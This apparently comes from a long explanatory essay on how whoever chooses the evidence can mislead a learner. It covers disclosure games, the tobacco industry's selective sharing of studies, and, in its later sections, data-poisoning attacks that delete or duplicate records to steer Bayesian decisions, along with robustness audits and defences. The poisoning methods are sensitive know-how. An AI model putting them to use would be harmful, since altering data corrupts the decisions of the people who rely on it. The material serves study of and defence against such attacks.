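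With three states, the worst applicant can do better than a middling one. Gao's example is a set of algorithms that forecast rain. The best and worst algorithms both miss rain in 10% of their forecasts, while the middling one misses it in only 5%. To pass for the best, the middling applicant would have to raise its share of misses to 10% by withholding other forecasts, which would cut 900 forecasts to 450. The worst applicant is short only of correctly predicted dry days and could keep 600. If both have plenty of data, the worst algorithm can therefore earn the higher rating. A middling applicant with a moderate amount of data may do best to submit everything, and the regulator will believe it.

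Imitation is possible only because the regulator doesn't know how much data the company has. If she knows that it treated 800 patients, she can tell that a file of 400 leaves out half of them, and unravelling starts again. Gao proves that the outcome approaches full information as this uncertainty shrinks to nothing. In the two-state case, the uncertainty doesn't have to shrink that far. If the regulator knows that the company treated between 600 and 1,000 patients, the largest file a weak-drug company can fake has 500, which is fewer than any effective-drug company would submit. An applicant can mislead her only if the largest amount of data she thinks possible is at least r times the smallest.

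This gives a reason for preregistration, the practice of recording a study publicly before it starts. If the registry entry states how many patients the study will enrol, the regulator can compare that number with the file. Some patients drop out of any trial, so the two will never match exactly. If up to a fifth might be missing for innocent reasons, the possible amounts of data span a factor of 1.25, which is too little to let a drug with a 40% success rate pass for one with 80%. But it is enough if the rival hypotheses are 40% and 44%. Then r is 1.1, and a company that enrolled 1,000 patients can drop 91 failures, submit the other 909 and show a success rate of 44%. Preregistration protects least against small exaggerations, because they require only a modest number of unexplained dropouts. It also does nothing about studies that the company never registered, unless the regulator refuses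 to consider them.

### Announcing a rule in advance

A strict standard of proof would have helped the judge by forcing a better investigation. A strict rule can't improve evidence the applicant already has, so it could help only by getting the applicant to disclose more of it. In the published version of *Evidence Games* (2017), Hart and colleagues prove that no rule can do this for a wide class of disclosure problems. The best policy the learner could commit to gives the same result as the equilibrium in which she just responds sensibly to what she sees.

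The dean example shows why. To get professors to reveal their rejections, she must pay at least as much for a rejection as for silence. But professors with rejections are worth 30, and those with nothing to show are worth 60. If she pays more for a rejection, she can bring one salary closer to what that group is worth by narrowing the gap. So the best she can do is pay both groups the same. The best single salary is 50, which she would have paid without committing to anything.

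Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to silence. They argue that courts should let juries draw adverse inferences when a defendant refuses to provide information, because a rule against such inferences is a commitment, and no commitment can do better than the equilibrium. Their argument assumes that jurors would draw the correct inference.

The theorem also assumes that every applicant wants the highest possible reward, and that applicants slightly prefer to tell the whole truth when doing so doesn't lower their reward. Hart and colleagues show that commitment can help if the first assumption fails. Suppose half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have a rejection and are worth 30. Those with a rejection want a salary as close to 50 as possible, perhaps because higher pay brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, all the professors stay silent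 and get 45. If the dean promises 35 for a rejection and 65 for silence, the two salaries are equally far from 50, so the professors with rejections have no reason to hide them, and everyone's pay is within 5 of their worth.

Commitment can help the learner even if all applicants want more, as long as they differ in their attitudes to risk. In *The (No) Value of Commitment*, Hancart (2025) gives a case where the learner promises a gamble to applicants who show less evidence and a safe, middling outcome to those who show more. The applicants with more evidence take the safe outcome. The learner gains from sorting them this way, although once they have revealed themselves she would rather give them less than she promised. Hancart also proves that in a broad class of such problems, commitment has no value if small changes to the learner's best policy never make her payoff jump.

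A regulator can still gain by setting rules before the applicant collects its data. Gao recommends that, if the applicant designs the study, the regulator should commit to accepting only the most detailed version of it. That rule changes what evidence exists, as the judge's strict standard does.

### Whether readers are sceptical enough

All these results rely on learners being suspicious enough of missing evidence, but not too suspicious. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. This made withholding worthwhile, and senders on average anticipated it correctly.

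*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students in New York that separated senders' silence from their selection of evidence. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. Its balls were lettered A to D, and As made up 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% in a yellow one. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

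Receivers knew how many balls the sender had to choose from. This did not cause unravelling, because a sender with 50 balls could show only one. Knowing the sample size protects a learner only if the applicant can submit the whole sample.

When the sender had just one ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which is correct. When the sender had 50 balls and showed an A, they put it at 0.64. If senders always showed their best ball, the right answer would have been 0.50, since even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time. Not all senders did, so an A still carried some information, and Farina and colleagues calculated how receivers should have responded to the senders' actual behaviour. By that standard, receivers made about two-thirds of the necessary correction. As the pool grew from 1 ball to 50, they should have lowered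 their guesses by about 26 points out of 100 for a given quality of evidence, and they lowered them by 17. When senders could show three balls and the pool grew from 3 to 50, receivers should have lowered their guesses by 43 points and lowered them by 28.

Senders couldn't lie in this game, and some seem to have been unwilling to mislead either. In the sessions with three balls to show and 50 to choose from, about 17% of senders belonged to a group that showed its best balls when the urn was red but often showed its worst when it was yellow. They earned less as a result, averaging 51 points a round, while senders who consistently showed their best evidence averaged 65.

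A larger pool sometimes improved the evidence. Senders who could show three balls sent more informative messages when they chose from ten balls than when they had only three. A red urn yields at least three As in ten draws about 90% of the time and a yellow one about 7% of the time, so three As are strong evidence of a red urn. With 50 draws, the figures are nearly 100% and 89%, so three As are very weak evidence because most senders can show them whichever urn they have.

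The experiment also gives reason to doubt simple disclosure mandates. Requiring senders to fill every available slot would have changed almost nothing when the pool was large, because they already filled at least 95% of the slots. It would have mattered when senders could show every ball they had, since they then showed only about two-thirds of them. But even there, simulations by Farina and colleagues give mixed results, because some senders stayed silent to avoid misleading receivers, and a mandate would remove the information in that silence. Receivers' mistakes were about as large with selected evidence as with silence, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

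Partial disclosure may be especially hard for receivers to interpret. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders had either one or two attributes to disclose. Senders revealed more unfavourable information when there were two, and they expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other. Receivers did not become more suspicious, so senders who disclosed bad news for this reason didn't need to.

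## The tobacco industry's selective use of genuine studies

A learner who never thinks about missing evidence lacks the regulator's protection, and someone with enough true results to choose from can move her beliefs almost anywhere. The best-known case is the American tobacco industry. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the heads of all but one of the major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December 1953, alarmed by two studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and announced it in full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers.

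*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) distinguishes two of the industry's methods. In selective sharing, the industry promoted independent research that suited it. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee sent a pamphlet stressing favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. In biased production, the industry funded its own research and published only the results that helped it.

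The tobacco companies did more than select genuine studies. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for 50 years, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. They also gave money to politicians, and smoking was already an ingrained habit, including among doctors and legislators. The history alone therefore can't show how much the selection of genuine studies achieved, which is why Weatherall and colleagues built a model of that selection.

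### What 100 trials can be made to show

Suppose a treatment succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time, and the truth is 55%. Each success favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of 11 to 9, and each failure favours the lower rate by the same ratio. Researchers run 100 trials and get 55 successes and 45 failures. The failures cancel 45 of the successes, and the remaining ten favour the true rate by (11/9)^10, or about 7.4 to 1.

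If a propagandist passes on only the 45 failures and the learner treats them as a random sample, the likelihood ratio is (11/9)^45, or about 8,350 to 1, in favour of the falsehood. Starting from even odds, she would be 88% confident in the higher rate after seeing the full record, but only about 0.01% confident after seeing the failures alone.

Because the likelihood ratios of independent items multiply, their logarithms add, and this gives the bound for a selection-naive learner:

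largest possible shift in log odds = sum of the log likelihood ratios of every item that points the chooser's way

The chooser reaches the bound by showing all of those items and nothing else. The bound grows with the pool, whichever hypothesis is true. In the example, each extra trial adds an average of 0.02 to the log odds of the truth under an honest summary, and an average of 0.09 to the log odds the propagandist can produce for the falsehood. He can therefore double the odds of the falsehood with about every eight extra trials.

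A chooser with 150 trials to pick from can move a naive learner from even odds to 8,350 to 1 in favour of something false practically every time. With a selection-aware learner, he would succeed at most once in 8,350 attempts, by the limit on misleading evidence that applied to the prosecutor.

A propagandist has less misleading evidence to share if he must share each study whole. Suppose the same 100 trials are divided into ten studies of ten, and three of those studies found more failures than successes, with 3, 4 and 4 successes. Sharing only those three gives odds of 5 to 1 for the falsehood. If the trials form a single study of 100, he has no study that favors the falsehood to share.

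### A propagandist among honest scientists

In the model, a group of scientists compares two actions. Everyone knows that action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, but the scientists think it might work slightly less often. They begin with random beliefs about which is better. In each round, those who favour B test it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A produce no new evidence about B. Each scientist then uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

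Policymakers run no tests. They begin by doubting B, hear from some of the scientists, and also update by Bayes' rule. The propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers each study in which B failed more often than it succeeded. He doesn't alter any result or influence any scientist. Weatherall and colleagues find that the scientists can all become more than 99% sure that B is better while the policymakers become nearly certain of the opposite.

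With ten trials per study and a success rate of 0.55, the average study of B has one more success than failure. About 26% of studies have more failures than successes, by an average of about three, and the propagandist passes only these on to the policymaker. Each scientist testing B therefore gives the propagandist, on average, 0.26 × 3.03, or 0.79, surplus failures a round. Each scientist the policymaker hears from directly gives her an average of one surplus success a round, so her belief drifts towards the truth only if she hears from more than 79% of the scientists testing B.

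| Trials per study | Success rate of B | Studies with more failures than successes | Share of scientists she must hear | Share if no study reaches her twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 41% | over 100% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 26% | 79% | 44% |
| 20 | 0.55 | 25% | 47% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 17% | 24% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The simulations by Weatherall and colleagues show the same pattern. Policymakers do better when studies are larger, when B's advantage is larger and when they hear from more scientists. A larger scientific community doesn't necessarily help them. A policymaker who hears from ten scientists will drift towards the truth if there are 12 in the field, but away from it if there are 20, because the other ten give the propagandist more studies to choose from.

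The last two columns of the table differ because the model counts some evidence twice. A policymaker may hear of an unfavourable study from both the scientist who ran it and the propagandist, and she treats the two reports as separate evidence. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic because repetition does make evidence more influential. (Mass repetition in the training data of language models raises a similar issue.) When they removed the double counting, the results were qualitatively similar, but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policymakers who heard many scientists. In the first row, a policymaker who hears everyone still goes wrong only because of double counting. Without it, the propagandist could add nothing to the complete record she already has.

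Earlier work with this kind of model found that scientists often do better when they are slow to agree, because they are less likely to settle on the wrong theory after a run of bad luck. But if the propagandist is influencing the public more than the scientists are, a longer debate gives him more rounds to mislead it, so the slow agreement that helps the scientists may make the public's beliefs worse.

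### Paying for research instead

A propagandist who produces his own evidence runs the same experiments as everyone else and hides the ones that favour B. To outweigh ten scientists who each run ten trials a round, he would need about 13 studies of the same size, or 130 trials. He would need only 23 trials if he published each failure as a separate study. Weatherall and colleagues find that he should always split his budget into the smallest studies he can get away with. A single study of 1,000 trials would have about one chance in 1,500 of favouring A.

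Selective sharing can work better than biased production because other people do the research. With 20 scientists in the field, of whom the policymaker hears ten, the propagandist wins without running any trials, and no one can dismiss the studies as industry-funded. Biased production works better when the field is small or its studies are large, since there may be few misleading results to share. In those cases, extra scientists only help the policymakers.

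A company that funds its own studies may need just one impressive result. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, analyse this for machine learning, where a researcher can test a new algorithm on many data sets and report only some of them. Suppose the algorithm is no improvement at all. A result passes a significance test at level a if chance alone would produce one at least that favourable with probability a or less. If the researcher has N independent results, the probability that none of them passes is (1 − a)^N, so

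chance that at least one result passes = 1 − (1 − a)^N

With 20 results and the usual level of 0.05, that is 64%.

Komiyama and Maehara prove that requiring a researcher to report more results can make false claims easier to make. Suppose a researcher has 40 results produced by chance alone, measured in standard deviations from zero, and reports the best 20. Those 20 will average about 0.8. An average of only 0.37 would be significant for 20 honestly reported results, because averaging unselected results cancels out much of the chance variation. This threshold falls as the number of reported results rises, but the average of the best half stays about the same.

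### Bayes' rule with the wrong account of selection

Weatherall and colleagues say that the policymakers in their model update rationally on all the evidence they have. A natural objection is that these policymakers ignore the fact that a propagandist chose what to send them.

Suppose B's success rate is either 0.55 or 0.45, and 20 scientists each test B ten times. A policymaker who starts at even odds sees only the five studies that the propagandist forwards, with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 successes. Taken at face value, they favour A over B by 25 to 1. But if she knows that there were 20 studies and that he forwards every one with more failures than successes, she can infer that each of the other 15 had at least five successes. A study does that 74% of the time if B's rate is 0.55 and 50% of the time if it is 0.45, so each missing study has a likelihood ratio of about 1.49 in B's favour. The 15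 together have a ratio of almost 400, which moves her odds from 25 to 1 against B to 16 to 1 in favour of B, which is in fact the better option.

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* identifies the mistake this sort of naive learner makes. Its receiver estimates a number by taking a weighted average of the observations she sees and a fixed benchmark, and ignores what might be missing. The paper proves that a Bayesian with certain beliefs should do the same. Her prior is a normal distribution centred on the benchmark, each observation is the true number plus normally distributed error, and the choice of which observations to show depends on neither the true number nor the observations themselves. Given those beliefs, the average minimises her expected squared error, whatever she is shown. The last belief is false when advocates choose the evidence. In this model, an observation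 with twice the weight counts as two independent confirmations, so prominence can mislead her in the same way as repetition.

The reply is therefore right that these learners are not fully rational, and claims that the tobacco strategy works on ideal reasoners go too far. It works on people who reason correctly from a false assumption about where their evidence came from. But that error is hard to avoid. The policymaker, like the listener who allowed for her friend's unmentioned losses, could correct for the missing evidence only because she knew how much was missing and why, whereas the tobacco companies told the public that they were hiring the best scientists to find the truth.

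Even partly distrusting a propagandist helps a policymaker. In the model with ten trials per study and a success rate of 0.55, a policymaker who halves the weight, in log odds, of everything the propagandist sends needs to hear from 40% of the scientists instead of 79%. But she has to know which source to distrust, which is hard because propagandists are often credentialed scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also warn that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

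### Which remedies would work

Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and that universities stop rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish. Alternatively, scientists could combine their small studies before publishing. The table suggests that larger studies could help a great deal. A policymaker must hear from 79% of scientists when each study has 10 trials, but only 8% when each has 100. Combining studies works only if nobody can separate the results and circulate the unfavourable ones.

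Statistical corrections have greater drawbacks. Komiyama and Maehara consider a stricter test that assumes the researcher has reported his best results. Someone reading one result out of a possible 20 would demand a significance level of about 0.0026 instead of 0.05. This would bring the rate of false claims back down to 5%, but an honest researcher whose single result had an 80% chance of passing the ordinary test would have only a 38% chance of passing the stricter one. The reader also has to know how many results there were to choose from, which the researcher is hiding.

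Komiyama and Maehara's preferred remedy is to have an inspector test the algorithm on a fresh, unselected sample of data sets and compare the average result with the researcher's. If the researcher's best 20 of 40 results average 0.8 and the inspector's 20 average zero, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, enough to reveal the selection in most cases. Komiyama and Maehara tried this with two standard classification methods on 66 data sets. One method was better on most of them. They could make the other look better by picking data sets, but the inspector could detect the selection. The inspector doesn't need to know how many results the researcher left out, though somebody has to pay for the new tests. Testing an algorithm on more data sets is much easier than repeating decades of research on smokers.

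From 1949 to 1987 the United States required broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used the rule to demand coverage of research favourable to it. Weatherall and colleagues model a journalist who reports one study for each side in every round. The policymakers still approach the truth, because the studies favouring B are slightly stronger on average, but more slowly. With ten trials per study and a success rate of 0.55, a balanced pair of studies moves them only about a quarter as far as two studies picked at random.

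*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* proposes giving opposing advocates equal numbers of slots for evidence instead of equal shares of the visible record. An institution would tie each slot to a particular observation before anyone knows its value, and leave the slot empty if the advocate withholds that observation. Suppose a fifth of all observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while his opponent shows only 4s. If each gets half of the visible record, a naive receiver estimates 6.5. With equal numbers of slots, the first advocate fills a fifth of his and the second fills four-fifths. The visible record is then 20% 9s and 80% 4s, so the receiver estimates 5 without having to correct for the advocates' selection.

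This result holds when there are many observations, the benchmark has almost no weight and both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. It fails if an advocate can move the weight of an empty slot to a more favourable observation. It also fails if only one side has slots, because that side withholds anything that would pull the average back, and the estimate moves to the most extreme value possible. Giving the other side even a small share of the slots can help a lot. When the observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one side acting alone can push the estimate to 1, but giving its opponent 1% of the slots lowers it to 0.91, which is still far above the true average of 0.5.

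None of these remedies works against a funder who influences which studies get done. Weatherall and colleagues describe earlier work on "industrial selection", in which a company finds scientists whose methods already tend to produce the results it wants and pays them to do more research. Manufacturers of drugs for irregular heartbeat funded studies that measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, and these studies found that they did. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing patients. Adding patients to the earlier studies would only have made their results more precise, and a policymaker who read all of them would still have been misled.

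## Deleting a few records from a survey

Whoever chooses a learner's evidence can sometimes change a decision by hiding less than 1% of it, whereas a propagandist who forwards five unfavourable studies out of twenty hides most of it. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) gives an example based on a real survey of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. The survey has usable measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties.

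A regulator must decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work to lower its radon level. The work costs 2,000. If she does nothing, the cost to health is 700 for each picocurie of radon per litre of air, up to 50,000. She can't measure the home yet, so she predicts its level from the survey. The expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so she orders the work.

Now suppose a developer who wants to avoid the work can delete homes from the survey before she sees it, except those in Lake County, where she might look most closely. He knows her data, her statistical model and her costs. She is selection-naive, meaning that she treats the homes that remain as the whole survey. After he deletes seven homes, leaving 912, her expected health cost falls to 1,976 and she decides to do nothing.

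Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was close. The original estimate was only 188 above the 2,000 cost of the work, and even the best six deletions they found only brought it level with that cost. By the regulator's original figures, the wrong decision costs her 188 on average, less than a tenth of the price of the work. The example shows how few deletions can tip a close decision, but it is little evidence about decisions with a wide margin.

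### Why homes in other counties matter

Many counties in a survey like this have only a few measured homes. If the regulator estimated each county from its own homes, the small counties' estimates would be very noisy, and if she used one average for the whole state, she would ignore real differences. Her model uses a compromise called partial pooling. It pulls each county's estimate towards a statewide pattern, which here consists of an overall average and an adjustment for the uranium in the county's soil. In the simplest version,

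weight on the county's own homes = n / (n + v)

where n is the number of homes measured there and v is the variance between homes in the same county divided by the variance of counties around the pattern. If v is 10, a county with ten homes gets half its estimate from its own data, and a county with two homes gets only a sixth. The rest comes from the statewide pattern, which depends on homes everywhere.

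Of the seven deleted homes, two were in Carver County, two in Marshall, and one each in Cottonwood, McLeod and St. Louis. In a slightly simplified calculation, removing them lowered Lake County's expected health cost by about 173 by reducing the predicted typical radon level there, and by another 46 by narrowing the predicted spread among homes. The spread matters because the model uses the logarithm of radon, while the health cost depends on radon itself. A home at twice the typical level adds more to the average cost than a home at half the typical level takes away, so a narrower spread means a lower expected cost.

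Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate when no one has tampered with the data, but it also lets deletions in other counties change the estimate for Lake County. Guarding Lake County's own records would therefore not have protected the decision. The deletions also had side effects. The developer removed homes with low radon in Carver County, which raised the expected health cost of a new home there.

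### How much one record counts

To see which records a conclusion depends on, give each one a weight: 0 if someone deletes it, 1 if it stays as it is, and 2 if someone duplicates it. A record's log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, assuming particular values for the unknown quantities. The learner's posterior is then proportional to

prior × exp(sum of each record's weight × its log likelihood)

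For any quantity h that she wants to estimate, such as the health cost in Lake County,

rate of change of the posterior mean of h with a record's weight = covariance of h with that record's log likelihood

The covariance is taken over her posterior. When a record's weight rises slightly, the log posterior at each set of values changes at a rate equal to the record's log likelihood there minus the posterior average of that log likelihood. Subtracting the average keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Multiplying this rate by h and averaging over the posterior gives the covariance, which proves the result.

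The regulator's posterior covers many possible versions of Minnesota. If a home's measurement is more probable in the versions where Lake County has a high health cost, that home raises her estimate of the cost, and deleting it will lower the estimate by roughly the covariance. She can calculate this for all 919 homes from one set of posterior samples.

With two hypotheses, the covariance of a hypothesis with a record's log likelihood is p(1 − p) times the record's log likelihood ratio, where p is the learner's current belief. If the treatment succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time, a success has a likelihood ratio of 11/9, whose natural log is about 0.20. For a learner at 0.5, the covariance is therefore 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05, and deleting one success does lower her belief by 0.05. For seven successes, the formula predicts a drop to 0.15, but her belief only falls to 0.20, because p(1 − p)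 shrinks as it moves away from 0.5.

### A limit on what seven records can do

For two hypotheses there is also an exact bound. Independent records multiply the odds, so

change in log odds from removing B records ≤ B × the largest log likelihood ratio of any record, ignoring its sign

With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, removing seven records or adding seven duplicates changes the odds by a factor of at most (11/9)^7, or about 4.1. After seeing all 100 trials, the learner was 88% confident in the higher rate. A chooser can lower her confidence to 65% by deleting seven successes, but would have to delete ten to return it to 50%.

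The bound is only useful if no single record can have a huge likelihood ratio. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 1. A reading of 5 then favours the higher mean by 90 to 1, and a reading of 10 by more than 13,000 to 1. Deleting one such reading can offset the evidence from many ordinary ones.

### Aiming at a chosen posterior

The radon example builds on *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025). Carreau and colleagues study what Naveiro and colleagues call posterior attraction, in which an attacker picks the beliefs he wants the learner to have, then looks for the deletions and duplications that bring her posterior as close to them as possible. They call the learner an "oblivious" Bayesian because her model doesn't account for an adversary.

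One test used data on 404 houses in the Boston area. Changing about 7% of the records cut the estimated effect of an extra room on a house's price from 3.2 to 0.8, while barely altering the estimated effect of the house's age. Another test used a randomised trial of small loans in Mexico with 16,560 records. The full data gave an average effect on business profits of −4.71, with a 95% interval that included zero. Twenty deletions or duplications changed this to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43, so a policymaker who had seen no reason to expand the loans would now have one.

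An attacker with plenty of data to edit may not need to know the learner's prior, unlike the prosecutor, whose best investigation depended closely on the judge's. When Carreau and colleagues repeated the Boston attack with a different prior, the attack picked similar houses.

Their method requires a full set of target beliefs, even about things the attacker doesn't care about. Naveiro and colleagues instead let him target just one average, or just the decision. In a simulated regression with 200 observations and two correlated predictors, they tried to move the first predictor's coefficient from about 2 to 0. They succeeded with 100 deletions or duplications, but the second coefficient also moved, from about −0.8 to 0.7, because the data determined the predictors' combined effect more precisely than each one's share of it. A learner who already has a good idea of the second coefficient might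 therefore notice the attack. When the attack also had to leave the rest of the posterior unchanged, the first coefficient fell only to about 0.5.

An attacker can also target her confidence. In the same simulation, 100 changes roughly quadrupled the posterior standard deviation of the first coefficient but moved its mean by no more than about 0.15. That would suit someone who, like the tobacco companies, profits from doubt. But 100 changes is half the sample, and Naveiro and colleagues allowed that many only for illustration.

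### Why a single ranking of records goes stale

A simple attack is to rank the records once using the covariance formula and change those at the top. In the simulated regression this worked at first, but its effect levelled off well short of what Naveiro and colleagues achieved by recalculating the covariances as the posterior changed.

The ranking becomes outdated because it describes the posterior before any deletions. Suppose two records both pull up one end of a regression line. The line passes close to both, so neither seems to have much influence. Once one is deleted, the line drops away from the other, which now pulls up that end alone and has far more influence than the original ranking gave it. An early deletion can also leave a highly ranked record with little influence.

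Naveiro and colleagues used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse to estimate how much more zinc there was at sites that flood often, allowing for other soil properties and the similarity of neighbouring sites. The coefficient was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples, or 13%, brought it down to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30, so a local authority would no longer have clear evidence that flooding mattered. They recalculated as they deleted samples, whereas ranking the samples only once, by covariance, did not bring the coefficient to zero even with 40 deletions.

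They also tried a more intuitive ranking, by how strongly each sample seemed to support the flooding effect. Deleting the top 20 left a median estimate of 0.27 and an interval that stayed above zero. The better attack removed only eight of those 20 samples. Someone inspecting the deleted samples might not have noticed anything odd, because they lay all along the river, included both types of site and were not just the most extreme readings.

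### Auditing honest studies

The same calculation can test a study that nobody has tampered with. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how few records an analyst would have to drop to change a study's conclusion. Trying every combination is impractical. There are over a billion ways to drop four records from 400, and testing them all at one second each would take 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate each record's influence and add up the largest influences in one direction to predict how many records they would need to drop. They then drop those records and rerun the analysis once. If the conclusion changes, they have proved that it is fragile, but if it doesn't, some other set of records might still change it.

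They applied this to several well-known economic studies. The first two rows of the table come from an experiment in Oregon that used a lottery to allocate places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The next two come from a Mexican programme of cash transfers to poor households, which also seemed to raise spending among their better-off neighbours. The last row combines seven trials of small loans. A result is statistically significant here if its 95% interval excludes zero.

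| Estimated effect | Records dropped to reverse its sign | Records dropped to end its significance |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid on whether people report health better than "poor" | 155 (0.66%) | 100 (0.43%) |
| Medicaid on days when poor health did not limit activities | 73 (0.33%) | 10 (0.05%) |
| Cash transfers on spending by poor households, last period | 697 (6.63%) | 435 (4.14%) |
| Cash transfers on spending by their neighbours, last period | 30 (0.70%) | 3 (0.07%) |
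| Small loans on positive profits, seven trials combined | 74 (0.21%) | 9 (0.03%) |

The Mexican loan trial's result was even more fragile. Dropping one of the roughly 16,500 households changed the estimated effect on profits from negative to positive, and dropping 15 made it positive and statistically significant.

Broderick and colleagues show that deleting a small fraction of the records can overturn a conclusion even when the model is exactly right and nothing in the data is unusual. This fragility depends mostly on the size of the effect compared with the variation between records. Suppose a million trials produce 505,000 successes and 495,000 failures, and we compare two hypotheses, success rates of 50.5% and 49.5%. The odds in favour of the higher rate are more than 10^86 to 1, but deleting 10,000 successes, just 1% of the records, brings them back to even. With ten million trials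 in the same proportions, the odds would be vastly higher, and deleting 1% of the records, all successes, would still bring them back to even.

More generally, Broderick and colleagues write

largest change from dropping a small share of the data ≈ noise × shape

The noise is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of records, and it doesn't shrink as the study grows. The shape depends mainly on the share of records dropped. For 1%, it is about 0.027 if the records' influences follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed 0.1. In a study of 10,000 people, dropping a well-chosen 1% could therefore change the sign of an effect less than about 2.7 standard errors from zero. In a study of a million, it could do so for an effect up to about 27 standard errors from zero. Standard errors measure how much an estimate would vary between random samples, and they become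 tiny in large studies, so a small standard error doesn't rule out this kind of fragility.

A fragile result isn't necessarily false. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding one, and suggest treating it as less likely to hold in a slightly different population. That seems right for an honest study, where nobody has searched for the 1% of records whose removal would change the result most. The worst case matters much more if the person supplying the data wants a particular answer, because they may find those records and leave them out.

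Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, use the covariance formula to extend the audit to Bayesian analyses that rely on random samples from the posterior. For the average of normally distributed data with a flat prior, they show that the prediction's error, as a proportion of the true change, equals the share of records dropped, so dropping 1% of the records gives a 1% error. The audit was accurate for linear regression but gave mixed results for models with many linked groups, such as the radon model. Broderick and colleagues found one case in which the prediction had the wrong sign. The audit predicted that dropping 0.5% of the records would lower an estimate of how much the effect of loans varied between countries, but dropping them raised it. Rerunning the analysis catches such errors. *Could dropping a few cells change the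 takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the audit to studies of gene activity and also notes that the approximation works best for small deletions.

### Robust likelihoods and other defences

One possible defence is a robust likelihood, which limits how much any one record can count. A normal distribution gives extreme readings almost no probability, which is why a reading of 5 could favour a mean of 1 over a mean of 0 by 90 to 1. The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails, so it gives extreme readings far more probability. With a Cauchy distribution of scale 1 centred on either 0 or 1, a reading of 5 favours 1 by only 1.5 to 1, and no reading can favour either centre by more than about 2.6 to 1.

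This gives the learner a guarantee about records she has never seen. If she knows that at most seven are missing, restoring them could change her odds by at most 2.6^7, or roughly 840-fold, under the Cauchy model. Under the normal model there is no limit, because a missing reading could be arbitrarily extreme. But 840-fold is a weak guarantee, and capping each record's likelihood ratio doesn't protect her against a chooser who deletes many ordinary records, such as those in the million trials, which each had a likelihood ratio of just 1.02 without a cap.

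Some robust methods instead raise every likelihood to a power below 1, so that each record counts for less. If the learner starts at even odds between two hypotheses, this doesn't change how many deletions it takes to bring her back there, because it shrinks the evidence from every record by the same proportion. She ends up less confident, which may be appropriate, but if her decision switches at even odds, changing it takes no more deletions than before.

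The results in the table also give reason for caution. The cash-transfer study had already excluded the neighbours' largest spending figures, yet three more deletions made its result lose significance. The combined analysis of loans used a Bayesian model designed for the long tails of business profits, and deleting nine of about 35,000 records had the same effect. This suggests that describing outliers better won't protect a result from a few deletions when the effect is small compared with the ordinary variation in the data. The loan analysis doesn't test capped likelihoods directly, though, because a record's log likelihood ratio can still grow without limit in its model, if slowly.

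A robust likelihood can also change the decision it is meant to protect. If the radon regulator gave the logarithm of radon a Cauchy distribution, her model would predict occasional homes with astronomical levels. Her expected health cost would be finite only because of the 50,000 maximum, so her decision would depend heavily on where she had set it.

Removing duplicates is easy but does little to stop an attacker. Carreau and colleagues point out that real data sets contain genuine duplicates, and that an attacker can succeed using only deletions, which are much harder to detect. An independent count of the records would reveal that seven homes were missing, although surveys lose that many for innocent reasons. A copy of the original file, held by someone other than the developer, would show which homes were missing.

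The audit would also have helped the regulator, even though she can't run it on homes whose records she never received. The attack left her estimate just 24 below the cost of the work, so she could have seen that the decision was close and measured the radon in Lake County again. Some Bayesian defences go further and include a model of the attacker in the analysis. According to Naveiro and colleagues, these defences deal with data that someone alters when a finished model is making predictions, and nobody has yet extended them to the data the model learns from.

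## Choosing the order of the evidence and when it stops

The developer who deleted seven homes left a gap that anyone with a copy of the survey could find. Someone who controls only the order of the evidence, or when it stops, doesn't have to remove anything from the record. This control has little effect on an exact Bayesian, but it can do a lot of damage to a model that learns from one small batch of data at a time.

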